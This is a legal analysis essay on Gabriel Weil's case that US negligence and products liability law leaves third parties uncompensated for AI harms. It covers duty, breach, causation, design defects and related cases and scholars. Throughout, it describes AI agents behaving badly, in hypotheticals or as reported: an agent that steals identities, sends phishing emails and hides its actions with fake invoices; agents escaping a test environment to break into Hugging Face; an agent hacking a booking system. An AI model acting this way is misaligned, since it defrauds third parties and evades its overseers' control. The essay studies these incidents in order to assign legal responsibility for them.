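# Gabriel Weil on why negligence and products liability fall short for AI harms

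## What someone harmed by an AI system must prove in a US court

In the United States, people injured by an AI system seek compensation mainly through tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Members of Congress are drafting bills on the subject, but as of late 2026, who pays still depends mostly on rules that state judges developed long before AI existed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued since 2024 that under these rules, developers of the most advanced AI systems pay for too little of the risk they create.

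*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way is to steal strangers' identities and send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or bank details. It also hides what it has done. In an interview a few weeks later, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil added that the user gives no further instructions, and that the agent runs up charges on the victims' credit cards and sends the user fake invoices that make the business look legitimate, so even a careful user would notice nothing.

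The victims cannot sue the agent, which owns nothing and which no court treats as a person. The user may have money, but the victims would have to show that the user was careless, and in Weil's hypothetical the user was not. Another company may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further for a narrower job) or scaffolded it (built the software through which it sends emails and opens accounts), but that company may not have been careless either. The remaining defendant is the developer, the firm that originally trained the model. Weil says the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may be no such precaution.

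This was a thought experiment in 2025, but it is less of one now. In August 2026 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, held an event on several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. LawAI (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among those that had just disclosed serious failures. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts warned US law might not cover rogue agents at all.

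### Weil and his texts

Weil came to AI from climate policy. In April 2024, the host of the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* still introduced him as a scholar who worked mainly on climate law. According to a Harvard College speaker biography, in February 2026 he worked at Touro University Law Center, was a non-resident senior fellow at LawAI, and regularly advised legislators. By October he had moved to the University of Houston Law Center, according to his Just Security author page, *Gabe Weil*.

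Weil makes the argument most fully in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, an 80-page law review article he posted in January 2024. Two shorter essays followed that year, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* on the legal site Lawfare and *Your AI Breaks It?* in the magazine Noema. *The Case for AI Liability* appeared in AI Frontiers in June 2025. The most recent, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, was published in Just Security on 30 October 2026 and calls for three changes to the law.

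Weil's climate background explains much of his approach. Greenhouse gas emissions are an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and economists usually want to put a price on it. A tax works well for carbon because a government can estimate how much each ton adds to the danger, whereas nobody can trace a flooded house to one driver's trip. Weil thinks the risk a given AI model adds is very hard to estimate in advance, but that an injury it causes will often be traceable to the model and its developer. He would therefore set the price afterwards, through lawsuits.

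### The five elements of negligence

American tort law is mostly common law, which judges have made one dispute at a time. Legislatures have added some parts by statute, such as suits for wrongful death. Weil notes that the basic principles of negligence are still much the same from state to state. A court cannot announce in advance how it will treat AI agents. It has to wait until someone is hurt and sues, and Weil worries that developers may make their most important decisions before the first such cases are over.

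As Weil explained on AXRP, the judge decides questions of law and the jury decides questions of fact. The judge decides whether a developer owes strangers any duty, while the jury decides whether the developer met that duty and sets the amount of damages. A judge can overturn a result that no reasonable jury could have reached.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, the plaintiff, has to prove five things. The first is duty. The phishing victims never bought anything from the developer, but that alone does not necessarily defeat their claim, since a driver owes care to pedestrians she has never met. The second is breach, meaning that the developer's conduct fell below reasonable care. The victims would have to name something the developer should have done but didn't. The third is factual cause, meaning that the emails would not have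 gone out if the developer had done that thing. A developer that skipped its tests for dangerous chemistry, for example, may well have been careless, but that would not help someone who lost her savings to a phishing email, because running those tests would not have stopped the email.

The fourth element, proximate cause, is harder to define. It limits liability to harms that follow closely enough from the careless conduct, and courts usually test this by asking whether the harm was foreseeable. The answer depends heavily on how one describes the harm. The developer will say that nobody could have predicted that a request to start a business would lead, several hundred steps later, to these particular thefts. The victims will say that an agent with an email account and an order to make money might obviously deceive people. Both descriptions are true, but Weil's law review article asks courts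 to adopt a "capacious" idea of foreseeability in AI cases, which would favour the victims' description.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a LawAI article on injuries that autonomous agents cause, would loosen the law at a different point from Weil. It argues that a developer should not benefit from the opacity of its own system, because that opacity results from design choices that put accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability. Foreseeability comes up at three stages of a negligence suit (duty, breach and proximate cause), and the article treats duty as the most urgent. It proposes clear categorical rules that favour plaintiffs on duty, but would keep the close look at the facts for breach and proximate cause so that liability does not spread too far. This position is more cautious than Weil's. The proposal is for personal injury cases, so it would not cover phishing victims who have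 lost only money.

Weil accepts that some chains of events are too long to support liability on any view. Suppose Meta publishes a model that anyone can download, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI rushes its next system under the competitive pressure, and that system injures someone. Meta's release made the injury more likely, but Weil says that holding Meta liable for it is not plausible.

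The fifth element is actual harm, which raises a problem that Weil does not discuss at length. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he describes the harm that negligence covers as physical injury, but the phishing victims lost money. Courts in many states refuse, with various exceptions, to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, so these plaintiffs could fail even if the developer was plainly careless. Fraud does cover lost money, but it requires a defendant who meant to deceive, and neither the user nor the developer did. If the agent had instead shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, actual harm would be easy to prove. The phishing example is therefore an odd illustration of negligence. It better illustrates the gap Weil wants to close, since a human who sent those emails would have committed a tort. A Rhode Island bill that he helped design would use that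 comparison with a human as the test.

If more than one company is liable, victims in states with joint and several liability can collect the whole sum from whichever defendant they choose, and the defendants settle the shares among themselves. In other states, each defendant pays only its own share. Neither rule helps victims if everyone in the chain took reasonable care.

### Other routes to the developer

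Negligence is one of four routes Weil considers. In the Noema essay, he called it the only one clearly available under current law. By the 2025 interview, he also treated products liability as established, at least in some settings. Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for harm from defective products. Adding this route has limited effect, because he expects a products claim against an AI developer to depend on much the same questions as a negligence claim. He regards the other two routes, vicarious liability and the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, as speculative for AI.

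Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's tort. If a delivery driver runs a red light on her round and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue her employer, however well the employer trained her. The same goes more generally for a principal whose agent commits a tort while acting on the principal's behalf. But the employer or principal is liable only if the employee or agent has committed a tort, and only a legal person can commit one. An AI system is not a legal person, so in the phishing case neither the user nor the developer is vicariously liable, even though the AI agent did wrong while doing a job it was given.

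Weil thinks the law could in principle move towards treating an AI system as capable of committing a tort, but the obstacle is considerable. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, the sole Reporter, or drafter, of the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" and denies that it is the legal agent of either. On this view, "agent" is an industry term with no legal consequences, and the system's ability to act alone does not make it a legal agent. Even if a court disagreed with DeMott, that might not help victims much, because the user, who gave the order and so looks most like an employer, did nothing wrong and may have little money.

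The last route, and the one Weil would most like courts to take, is strict liability. People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the injuries that result even if they were careful, and he believes the same rule should apply to training and deploying frontier AI systems. He says this would not be a major legal innovation, given an accurate view of the risks. But he does not expect judges to adopt it by default, because treating a kind of software development like blasting with dynamite will seem strange to them.

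### Which harms Weil has in mind

Weil was content to leave harms to an AI system's own users to ordinary negligence law, though he allowed that courts might want to protect minors further. Users can leave for a competitor, and companies that harm their customers lose business, so they already have some reason to be careful. When his interviewer raised a family's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI after a young user's suicide, Weil put it outside his main concern for this reason. The people who received the phishing emails are third parties, neither developers nor users, so they can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere.

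Among harms to third parties, Weil distinguishes alignment failures from capability failures and misuse. In an alignment failure, a system does something its user did not want, either by pursuing the user's goal through means the user would reject or by pursuing some other goal. The phishing agent is an example of the first kind. For the second, Weil imagines an agent that scams people because it wants money for scientific experiments of its own. He wants developers to pay for any foreseeable harm that alignment failures cause to third parties, even if the developers took reasonable care. He argues partly that this rule should be acceptable to people who disagree about the danger, since a developer that thinks alignment failures are rare should not much mind having to pay for them.

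A capability failure comes from a lack of skill, as when a self-driving car misjudges a turn or a medical system misses a diagnosis. Weil would hold AI to the standard for a human driver or doctor in these cases, because a stricter rule would slow the spread of systems that, on average, prevent injuries and deaths. He adds that the human benchmark should not last forever, and that once machines do all the driving, the standard of care should be based on what machines can do.

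Weil finds misuse the hardest case. In his Noema essay's example, a user jailbreaks a model (gets around its safeguards) and uses it to run a huge internet scam. If the developer did all the standard testing first, it probably owes the victims nothing under current law, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil thinks a developer should pay if it left out a reasonable safeguard. He hesitates to go further because the abilities that help a scammer are often the ones that help everybody else, and the developer does not capture all of the benefit. He would extend liability only where the risks to outsiders exceed the benefits to outsiders. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objected that scammers are often abroad or penniless, so a victim who can sue only the scammer may in practice have nobody to sue.

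The objection shows an uncomfortable result of Weil's approach. The victim of the jailbroken model and the victim of the misaligned agent could receive identical emails and lose identical sums, but their claims against the developer could have different outcomes because of what a user neither of them has met intended. It can also be unclear what the user wanted. Labenz described a programmer who tells a coding agent to fetch data as fast as possible. The agent opens a thousand accounts to get around a limit on requests, and the service supplying the data collapses. Weil called this an edge case and said that a human who did the same might face a claim in contract or negligence.

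In a February 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil wrote that he was "highly confident" in his account of existing US tort law and its limits, and that other scholars contest it only "on the margin". He conceded that his proposals for reform are much more controversial. His confidence seems justified for the elements of negligence, but on the limits of existing law it was too strong, or has become so. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, agrees that many scholars find existing liability rules inadequate for AI, but accuses them of "technological exceptionalism". In a later Lawfare essay, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume. This is a disagreement about the main point, but it doesn't directly address Weil's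 argument. The scholars Herbosch criticises say that opaque and unpredictable systems upset the legal idea of causation, whereas Weil expects many AI injuries to be fairly easy to trace. He doubts that victims who had traced an injury to a developer's model could show that the developer had been careless.

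## Proving that the developer was careless

If the judge accepts that the developer owed the phishing victims a duty of care, the victims must then prove breach by naming something the developer should have done. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Weil said he expects courts to look for "some off the shelf technique or practice" that a reasonable company would have used and that would have prevented the injury.

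The victims' lawyers could argue that the developer should have trained the model harder against deceiving people, tested it on long money-making tasks before release, had a second model read its outgoing messages, or made it ask permission before writing to strangers. The developer will probably reply that it did train and test the model, and that a monitor could have missed the emails because this agent was good at hiding what it did. Asking permission would have been a real safeguard, but few people running a business want an agent that stops before every email.

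Weil thinks many claims will fail because the victims can't prove carelessness. He said on AXRP that even the leading laboratories don't really know how to build safe systems. If no known technique reliably stops an agent from pursuing a lawful goal by fraud, the victims may find no precaution that the developer failed to take. Keeping the agent off the market would have prevented the thefts, but Weil expects courts to refuse to count that as a precaution.

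He bases this on how courts treat drivers. When someone in an SUV runs over a pedestrian, Weil writes, the court in practice asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter sedan would have done. Those last two questions plainly bear on whether the driver behaved reasonably, and Weil concedes that no formal rule excludes them. He expects courts to be equally narrow with AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling one.

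The same view explains the Noema essay's jailbreak example, where Weil expects the developer to escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Knowing about a danger usually counts against a defendant, but Weil seems to reason that the engineers had no stronger safeguard to use.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) are more hopeful than Weil about existing law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* described almost the same case a year before Weil published his, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law for failing to take reasonable precautions against such a malfunction. But they did not say which precautions, and Weil thinks the victims will be unable to specify them.

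### When every company does the same

In older industries, a plaintiff can often point to a precaution that the defendant's competitors take and the defendant did not. Courts treat industry custom, the precautions that firms in an industry usually take, as evidence of reasonable care, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that failing to follow it strongly suggests negligence. Frontier AI has only a handful of companies and few settled practices, so a plaintiff has little to compare a developer with. A developer that does what its rivals do also looks careful, even if all of them are taking a large risk.

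Weil criticized Anthropic on this ground in 2024. California was considering SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, and Anthropic proposed in a letter to lawmakers that a developer should share liability for an actual catastrophe if it happened partly because the developer's safety plan did not meet "best practices or relevant standards". Weil pointed out that Anthropic had described AI safety in the same letter as a field where "best practices are the subject of original scientific research". If so, following them may not protect anyone. A developer could put state-of-the-art safeguards on a model, and someone could still use it to shut down a city's power grid. Weil thought it might be more responsible to hold the model back until the science improved, which a best-practices standard would not require.

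Weil accepts that some developers will be found negligent. The easiest case to prove is against a company that left out a well-established safety measure that its competitors use and that would have prevented the injury. A 2024 RAND report, quoted in the blog post *AI Liability* (2024), likewise warned developers that skipping leading safety practices increases their risk of liability.

But Weil's Noema essay describes the law too narrowly when it says developers are liable only for omitting well-established measures. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. They had no working radio receivers and so missed the weather reports. Most tug companies at the time did not supply receivers, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, still ruled against the tugs' owner. Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt "new and available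 devices". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the same point about AI, explaining that US courts ask what practice is reasonable, which may be more than what is common.

So a developer cannot defend itself just by showing that everyone else was equally lax. However, tug owners could buy the radio. *The T.J. Hooper* helps the phishing victims a good deal if a better way of controlling agents exists and the industry has found it too slow or expensive, but not if nobody has invented one. Weil's point about custom is therefore weaker than he suggests, but his point about unsolved science still holds.

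Hand later expressed the test for breach as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose with nobody aboard, and Hand said that its owner was careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives figures that show how this might work for AI, although he uses them to make a point about insolvency. A developer faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column shows the loss multiplied by the remaining risk.

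| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million |

Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme costs another $150 million and removes $800 million of expected loss, so a developer that stops at the advanced one is negligent. If a developer pays for the comprehensive programme and the catastrophe happens anyway, the victims can no longer name a cheap precaution that it left out. They can only argue that it should have cancelled the release, which would have removed the remaining $200 million of expected loss. The formula allows this argument, because it counts whatever everyone loses by not having the model as the burden of cancelling, and the release was negligent if that burden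 is less than $200 million. Weil claims that courts will not make this calculation.

### Whether the release itself can be careless

In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, Weil argues that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on harm from emergent behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He accepts Weil's point about driving, and gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier. He thinks few if any judges would let a jury call that negligent. But he attributes this to social norms, under which people accept the ordinary risks of driving but do not similarly accept a company releasing a system with a significant chance of dangerous behaviour on the ground that nobody could predict it. Jurors will also hear little about the distinction between doing an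 activity carelessly and doing it at all, since California's standard instruction simply tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

The cases he cites support the principle, but they are less useful to the phishing victims. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows or should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone". It's hard to imagine a plaintiff proving that about a general-purpose model that millions of people use for harmless work. Ramakrishnan also quotes the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk to others. The woman hit by the ball lost that case because balls were so rarely hit out of the ground. Judges can also keep the question from the jury.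 A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, recognises that a court may find no duty where the plaintiff's complaint is that the defendant made the product at all.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour, argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI, for example, answered a suit over a teenage user's suicide by saying it had tested thoroughly and had safety guardrails. This is weaker evidence against Weil than it looks, because on his account the plaintiff has to show what would have prevented the harm, so the developer doesn't need to argue that it was unpreventable.

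Plaintiffs have at least found specific failures to allege. In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI over the death of a woman killed by her son after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. The woman was a third party, so her case is closer to Weil's concerns than the suits over users' suicides. According to Ramakrishnan, the complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. If a jury believes that, breach may not be difficult to prove.

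The bank would still have to show that a longer evaluation would have prevented the death. Weil argues that this is hard to prove when nobody can trace a model's behaviour through its inner workings. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation when there is good evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. On this reasoning, phishing victims who proved that a developer had carelessly skipped its fraud tests would have a fair chance of getting the question of causation to a jury.

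Ramakrishnan is more convincing than Weil about what the law permits. The rest of Weil's claim is a prediction about how judges will rule when a careful developer releases a model with a known residual risk, and no court has yet decided such a case. Weil still holds his view in an October 2026 essay whose title ends "Current Law Falls Short".

### Statutes and published safety plans

The victims could prove carelessness more easily if a legislature had already required the precaution. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred can itself establish negligence. The obvious candidates for this are California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents.

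The phishing agent closely fits part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which, as Ramakrishnan notes, includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be theft by false pretence if a human did it. But the definition applies only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Ordinary phishing does far less harm than that. The statute also leaves most of the content of the safety plan to the developer, so it doesn't give a court much of an external standard.

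A published plan can still be useful evidence. If a developer promised to test its agents for deception and then didn't, the victims can quote the company's own description of what care requires. If it kept its promises, it will tell the jury so, but that won't necessarily protect it from liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues say courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient. A plan written for SB 53, however, will deal mainly with large disasters and may promise nothing about consumer fraud.

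Another California law from 2025, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously, but victims must still prove that the developer was careless.

### Letting the behaviour speak for itself

Tort law sometimes lets a plaintiff win without identifying what the defendant did wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what had happened inside, but the court let the jury infer carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this doctrine res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself".

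The phishing victims would like a jury to draw the same inference about the agent that defrauded them. The traditional version of the doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is hard to show when a user was giving the agent instructions. The Restatement (Third) drops that requirement and allows the inference when accidents of this type ordinarily happen because of negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. The victims may still fail under this version, because if Weil is right that agents can commit fraud even after a developer has taken every known precaution, the fraud is weak evidence that this developer was careless.

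Ramakrishnan proposes a rule for cases where a model acts much as a human agent would and does something that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. That behaviour alone would be enough to get the plaintiff to a jury on breach. Products law already has a similar rule for malfunctions. He also suggests a stronger version that would require the developer to prove it was careful. He reasons that after behaviour this bad, the developer probably either missed a serious risk it could have detected or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Weil would presumably answer that current law tolerates releasing a model despite a known risk.

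The difficulty of proving carelessness is also a practical reason for the change. Ramakrishnan thinks most victims of egregious behaviour could eventually find evidence of carelessness, but that the expense lowers their settlements and may stop some from suing. Expert witnesses would be hard to find because many of the outside specialists who test frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to go on testing.

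Not every misbehaving agent would qualify. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. Even if the hacking was a crime, losing a place in a fitness class is not a serious injury.

The phishing victims lost much more, and Ramakrishnan's rule would let them get the question of breach to a jury without naming a precaution. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful, whereas under Weil's preferred rule it would have to pay regardless. The victims would also need another reform, because they lost only money and negligence law usually imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would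 be fraud if a human did it. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court let victims of fraud sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had cheated them.

He is confident about this duty only where the victim reasonably believed the lie. A woman who typed her password into a convincing copy of her bank's website would probably meet that condition. If the agent instead assembled her identity from leaked data, she would need to rely on a different duty, perhaps one based on the criminal law on identity theft, because she never relied on anything the agent told her.

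In *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026), a Boston College article, Zachary Henderson would leave the rules much as they are. He argues that negligence and products liability are flexible and have a long record of dealing with new technology, and that strict liability for all AI harms would be a mistake because an AI treadmill is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Weil could agree about the treadmill, since he wants strict liability only for frontier systems. Henderson would handle potential catastrophes through specific legislation and leave most harms that are not torts to insurance. The phishing victims would still have to prove a breach of duty, and if they couldn't, they would have to rely on somebody's insurance to cover them.

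A higher standard of care helps victims only if the developer could have done more. Courts can raise the standard under negligence law, and Weil notes that they already hold airlines to a higher duty of care than ordinary defendants. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, raises the same difficulty in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. He writes that if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies and users must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

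### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An OpenAI model's break-in to Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026 makes a much better negligence case than the phishing emails. Hugging Face's lawyers could ask why the model was able to reach anyone else's computers, without having to explain how to make a model trustworthy. They might say that OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the internet, had outsiders attack the barrier before relying on it, kept working passwords out of the model's reach, or watched the test live and stopped it as soon as the model contacted an outside machine. Security engineers have long used measures like these to study malicious software, so this case has a custom to measure OpenAI against.

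The danger was also foreseeable. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues had already imagined a case in which a company tests a model's abilities and a computer worm that the model wrote escapes the test environment. Weil's argument is weakest in such cases, because containing a model during a test is a more familiar problem than giving it good goals. But the argument still has some force. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might escape through one that no reasonable engineer knew about, and the plaintiff would again be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

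Hugging Face might also prove that OpenAI had been careless and still recover nothing, if its losses were mainly the money it spent understanding the threat and protecting itself. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database without damaging anything, which forces the company to spend a lot of money in this way. He says tort law currently offers no redress for this, and that a court wanting to help would have to create a new duty based on the federal computer crime statute.

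## Treating the AI model as a defective product

Victims who cannot show that a developer was careless may do better with a products liability claim. Such a claim depends on the condition of the product, so even a careful company can lose. The phishing victims would have to prove that the model is a product, that a commercial seller distributed it, and that a defect in it caused their losses.

### Product or service

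The products liability volume of the Restatement (Third), published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". The lawyers Berbari and Laws explain that courts have typically excluded software from this definition because it is intangible, and have treated it as a service or information instead. This leaves the injured person with an ordinary negligence claim.

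Weil argues that courts classify something as a product or a service for policy reasons, so everyday speech is a poor guide to the label. In his example, a pharmacist who hands over a bottle of pills provides a service, while a hair salon sells a product. In *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985), the California Supreme Court spared pharmacies strict liability partly because it feared they would stop stocking useful drugs that carried some risk. In *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), New Jersey's highest court let a customer injured by a permanent-wave lotion bring a strict liability claim against the salon that applied it. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Weil expected courts to usually keep treating pure software as a service, and thought AI built into physical goods had a better chance of counting as a product.

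Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks judges should decide the question on policy grounds, but reaches the opposite conclusion. She points out that under the Restatement, judges should settle doubtful cases by looking at the reasons for strict liability, which include mass production and the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a factory. One federal appeals court treated navigation charts as products because every buyer got the same chart, while an Ohio court refused to treat a one-of-a-kind swimming pool as a product. On this approach, ChatGPT is a product because everyone gets the same underlying model, but an agent fine-tuned on one law firm's files may be a service.

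Products liability is harder to apply to bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court rejected a products liability claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by people who became severely ill after relying on it, because the court regarded the book's contents as "pure thought and expression". A chatbot that gives dangerous advice seems much like that book, but the phishing agent seems less like it because it opened accounts and ran up charges as well as writing emails.

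### Who counts as a seller

Products liability applies only to businesses that sell or distribute products. Weil says this excludes free models and models fine-tuned for a single customer. It also excludes a system that a developer uses only inside its own company, however dangerous it is. This last exclusion would be a problem for Hugging Face, because the break-in came from OpenAI's own evaluation and not from anything OpenAI supplied to a customer.

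Weil is too quick about free models, because the Restatement also covers companies that give products away to promote other commercial activity, such as handing out samples. A free chatbot that advertises a paid subscription seems to fit easily, while a hobbyist who posts a model online for nothing does not. A large company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) falls somewhere in between.

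Customisation may not protect the original developer either. The firm that adapts a model for one client may be providing a service, but the developer sold the same base model to thousands of firms. Sharkey would treat that model as a component, and makers of defective components can be liable for the injuries those components cause. She also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), where the US Supreme Court held that equipment makers could owe sailors a warning about asbestos parts that others added later. She suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to act once it learns that people are fine-tuning the generator on child abuse material. But the Court limited its rule to equipment that requires the dangerous part, and an image generator works without that material.

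### What counts as a defect

A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. The seller is liable no matter how much it spent on quality control, and Weil considers this the closest products law comes to genuine strict liability. He doesn't expect it to matter much for AI, because the equivalent would be something like shipping a copy of a model with the wrong weights. The phishing agent ran on the model its developer meant to sell. The victims could argue that the model departed from the developer's published description of how it should behave. But every copy would depart from it in the same way, and the law treats a fault shared by every unit as a design defect.

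A warning defect is a failure to give people the information they need to use the product safely. Weil expects a few such cases, but thinks companies will protect themselves from liability with disclaimers that do little to make anyone safer. Warnings help third parties even less. The developer might have warned the user that the agent could deceive people, but the people who received its emails would never have seen the warning.

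That leaves design defects, where Weil expects most of the litigation. The plaintiff typically proposes a reasonable alternative design, and the court weighs the added safety against any increase in price or loss of performance and other features. Suppose the victims propose that a second model read every outgoing email. If this monitor would cost $2 million a year to run and prevent $10 million of theft, the agent without it is defective. If the monitor would catch only $1 million of theft, or would block so many honest emails that customers lost more than the thefts cost, the agent is not defective on this ground. If agents hide fraud so well that no known monitor or training method would catch it, the victims have no alternative design to propose.

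A court would make almost the same calculation about the developer's conduct in a negligence case. Weil therefore doubts that persuading a court to treat a model as a product "moves the ball that much". In his view, a developer still will not be liable for failing to solve a problem that safety science has not solved.

He concedes that products liability has one advantage for victims, which is that showing a product was unreasonable can be easier than showing a person was. A developer sued for negligence can tell the jury about its months of testing, but in a design defect case that testing matters much less if a better design was available. The company that built the agent on top of the developer's model may also be liable for the defect, even if it was careful, because strict liability generally extends to every seller of the product. Some states, however, protect innocent retailers.

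Sharkey thinks this advantage is large. She prefers products liability because it focuses on the product rather than the "often-opaque practices of AI developers". She also expects lawsuits to reveal information about risks, as they do with medicines. Drug companies run trials before the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, but some dangers emerge only when a larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep looking for them. For AI, Sharkey likewise wants close review before release and lawsuits afterwards, and she thinks lawsuits could fill the gap until regulators know enough to write good rules.

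None of this quite meets Weil's objection, since Sharkey says products liability makes manufacturers pay for "avoidable harm".

### Proving a defect without a safer design

Weil's conclusion depends on how strictly courts require an alternative design. Sharkey calls this requirement "especially demanding" and says courts have not widely adopted it, though most weigh a design's risks against its usefulness in some way.

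California's rule is more favourable to the victims than the one Weil describes. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's highest court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove a design defect. One is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The feasibility of a safer design is one factor in that balance, along with the gravity and likelihood of the danger. The developer would therefore have to justify the agent it sold, even if the phishing victims didn't propose a better one. It might well succeed, since a general-purpose agent has very large benefits.

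The other way is the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, plead this kind of defect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test could also fit the phishing victims' case. Hardly anyone who asks an agent to start a business expects it to steal identities, and the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody knew how to prevent it. The victims need not have bought the agent. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict products liability to bystanders and said that, if anything, they deserve more protection than buyers, who at least have a chance to inspect the product.

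The test has limits that may matter a good deal for AI. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court reserved it for cases where ordinary experience tells people how safely a product should perform. The court found that how a car's wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision was too technical for the test. The victims would say that not committing fraud is a simple expectation, while the developer would say that people have no settled expectations about what an agent does over several hundred steps. Sharkey reports that one California state court has rejected the test for social media, partly because each user's experience of the platform was different. Disclaimers could also lower consumers' expectations.

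The Restatement's rule for malfunctions might also help. A jury may infer a defect that no one has identified if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and other causes don't fully explain it. If a new car's brakes fail on the way home from the dealer, the driver does not need to show which part was faulty or design a better one. The rule can also apply to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a jury trial on a family's claim that a Toyota Camry had accelerated on its own, although the family's experts could not identify the precise software fault.

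An agent that commits fraud against its user's wishes has arguably malfunctioned. The developer would reply that the agent did what the user asked, which was to make money, and that the instruction or the software around the model might explain the fraud. The rule fits best when a product plainly fails to do its job, and it's not obvious that obeying the law is part of an agent's job the way stopping a car is part of a brake's. A court that considered obeying the law part of the job could let the victims win without requiring them to show an alternative design.

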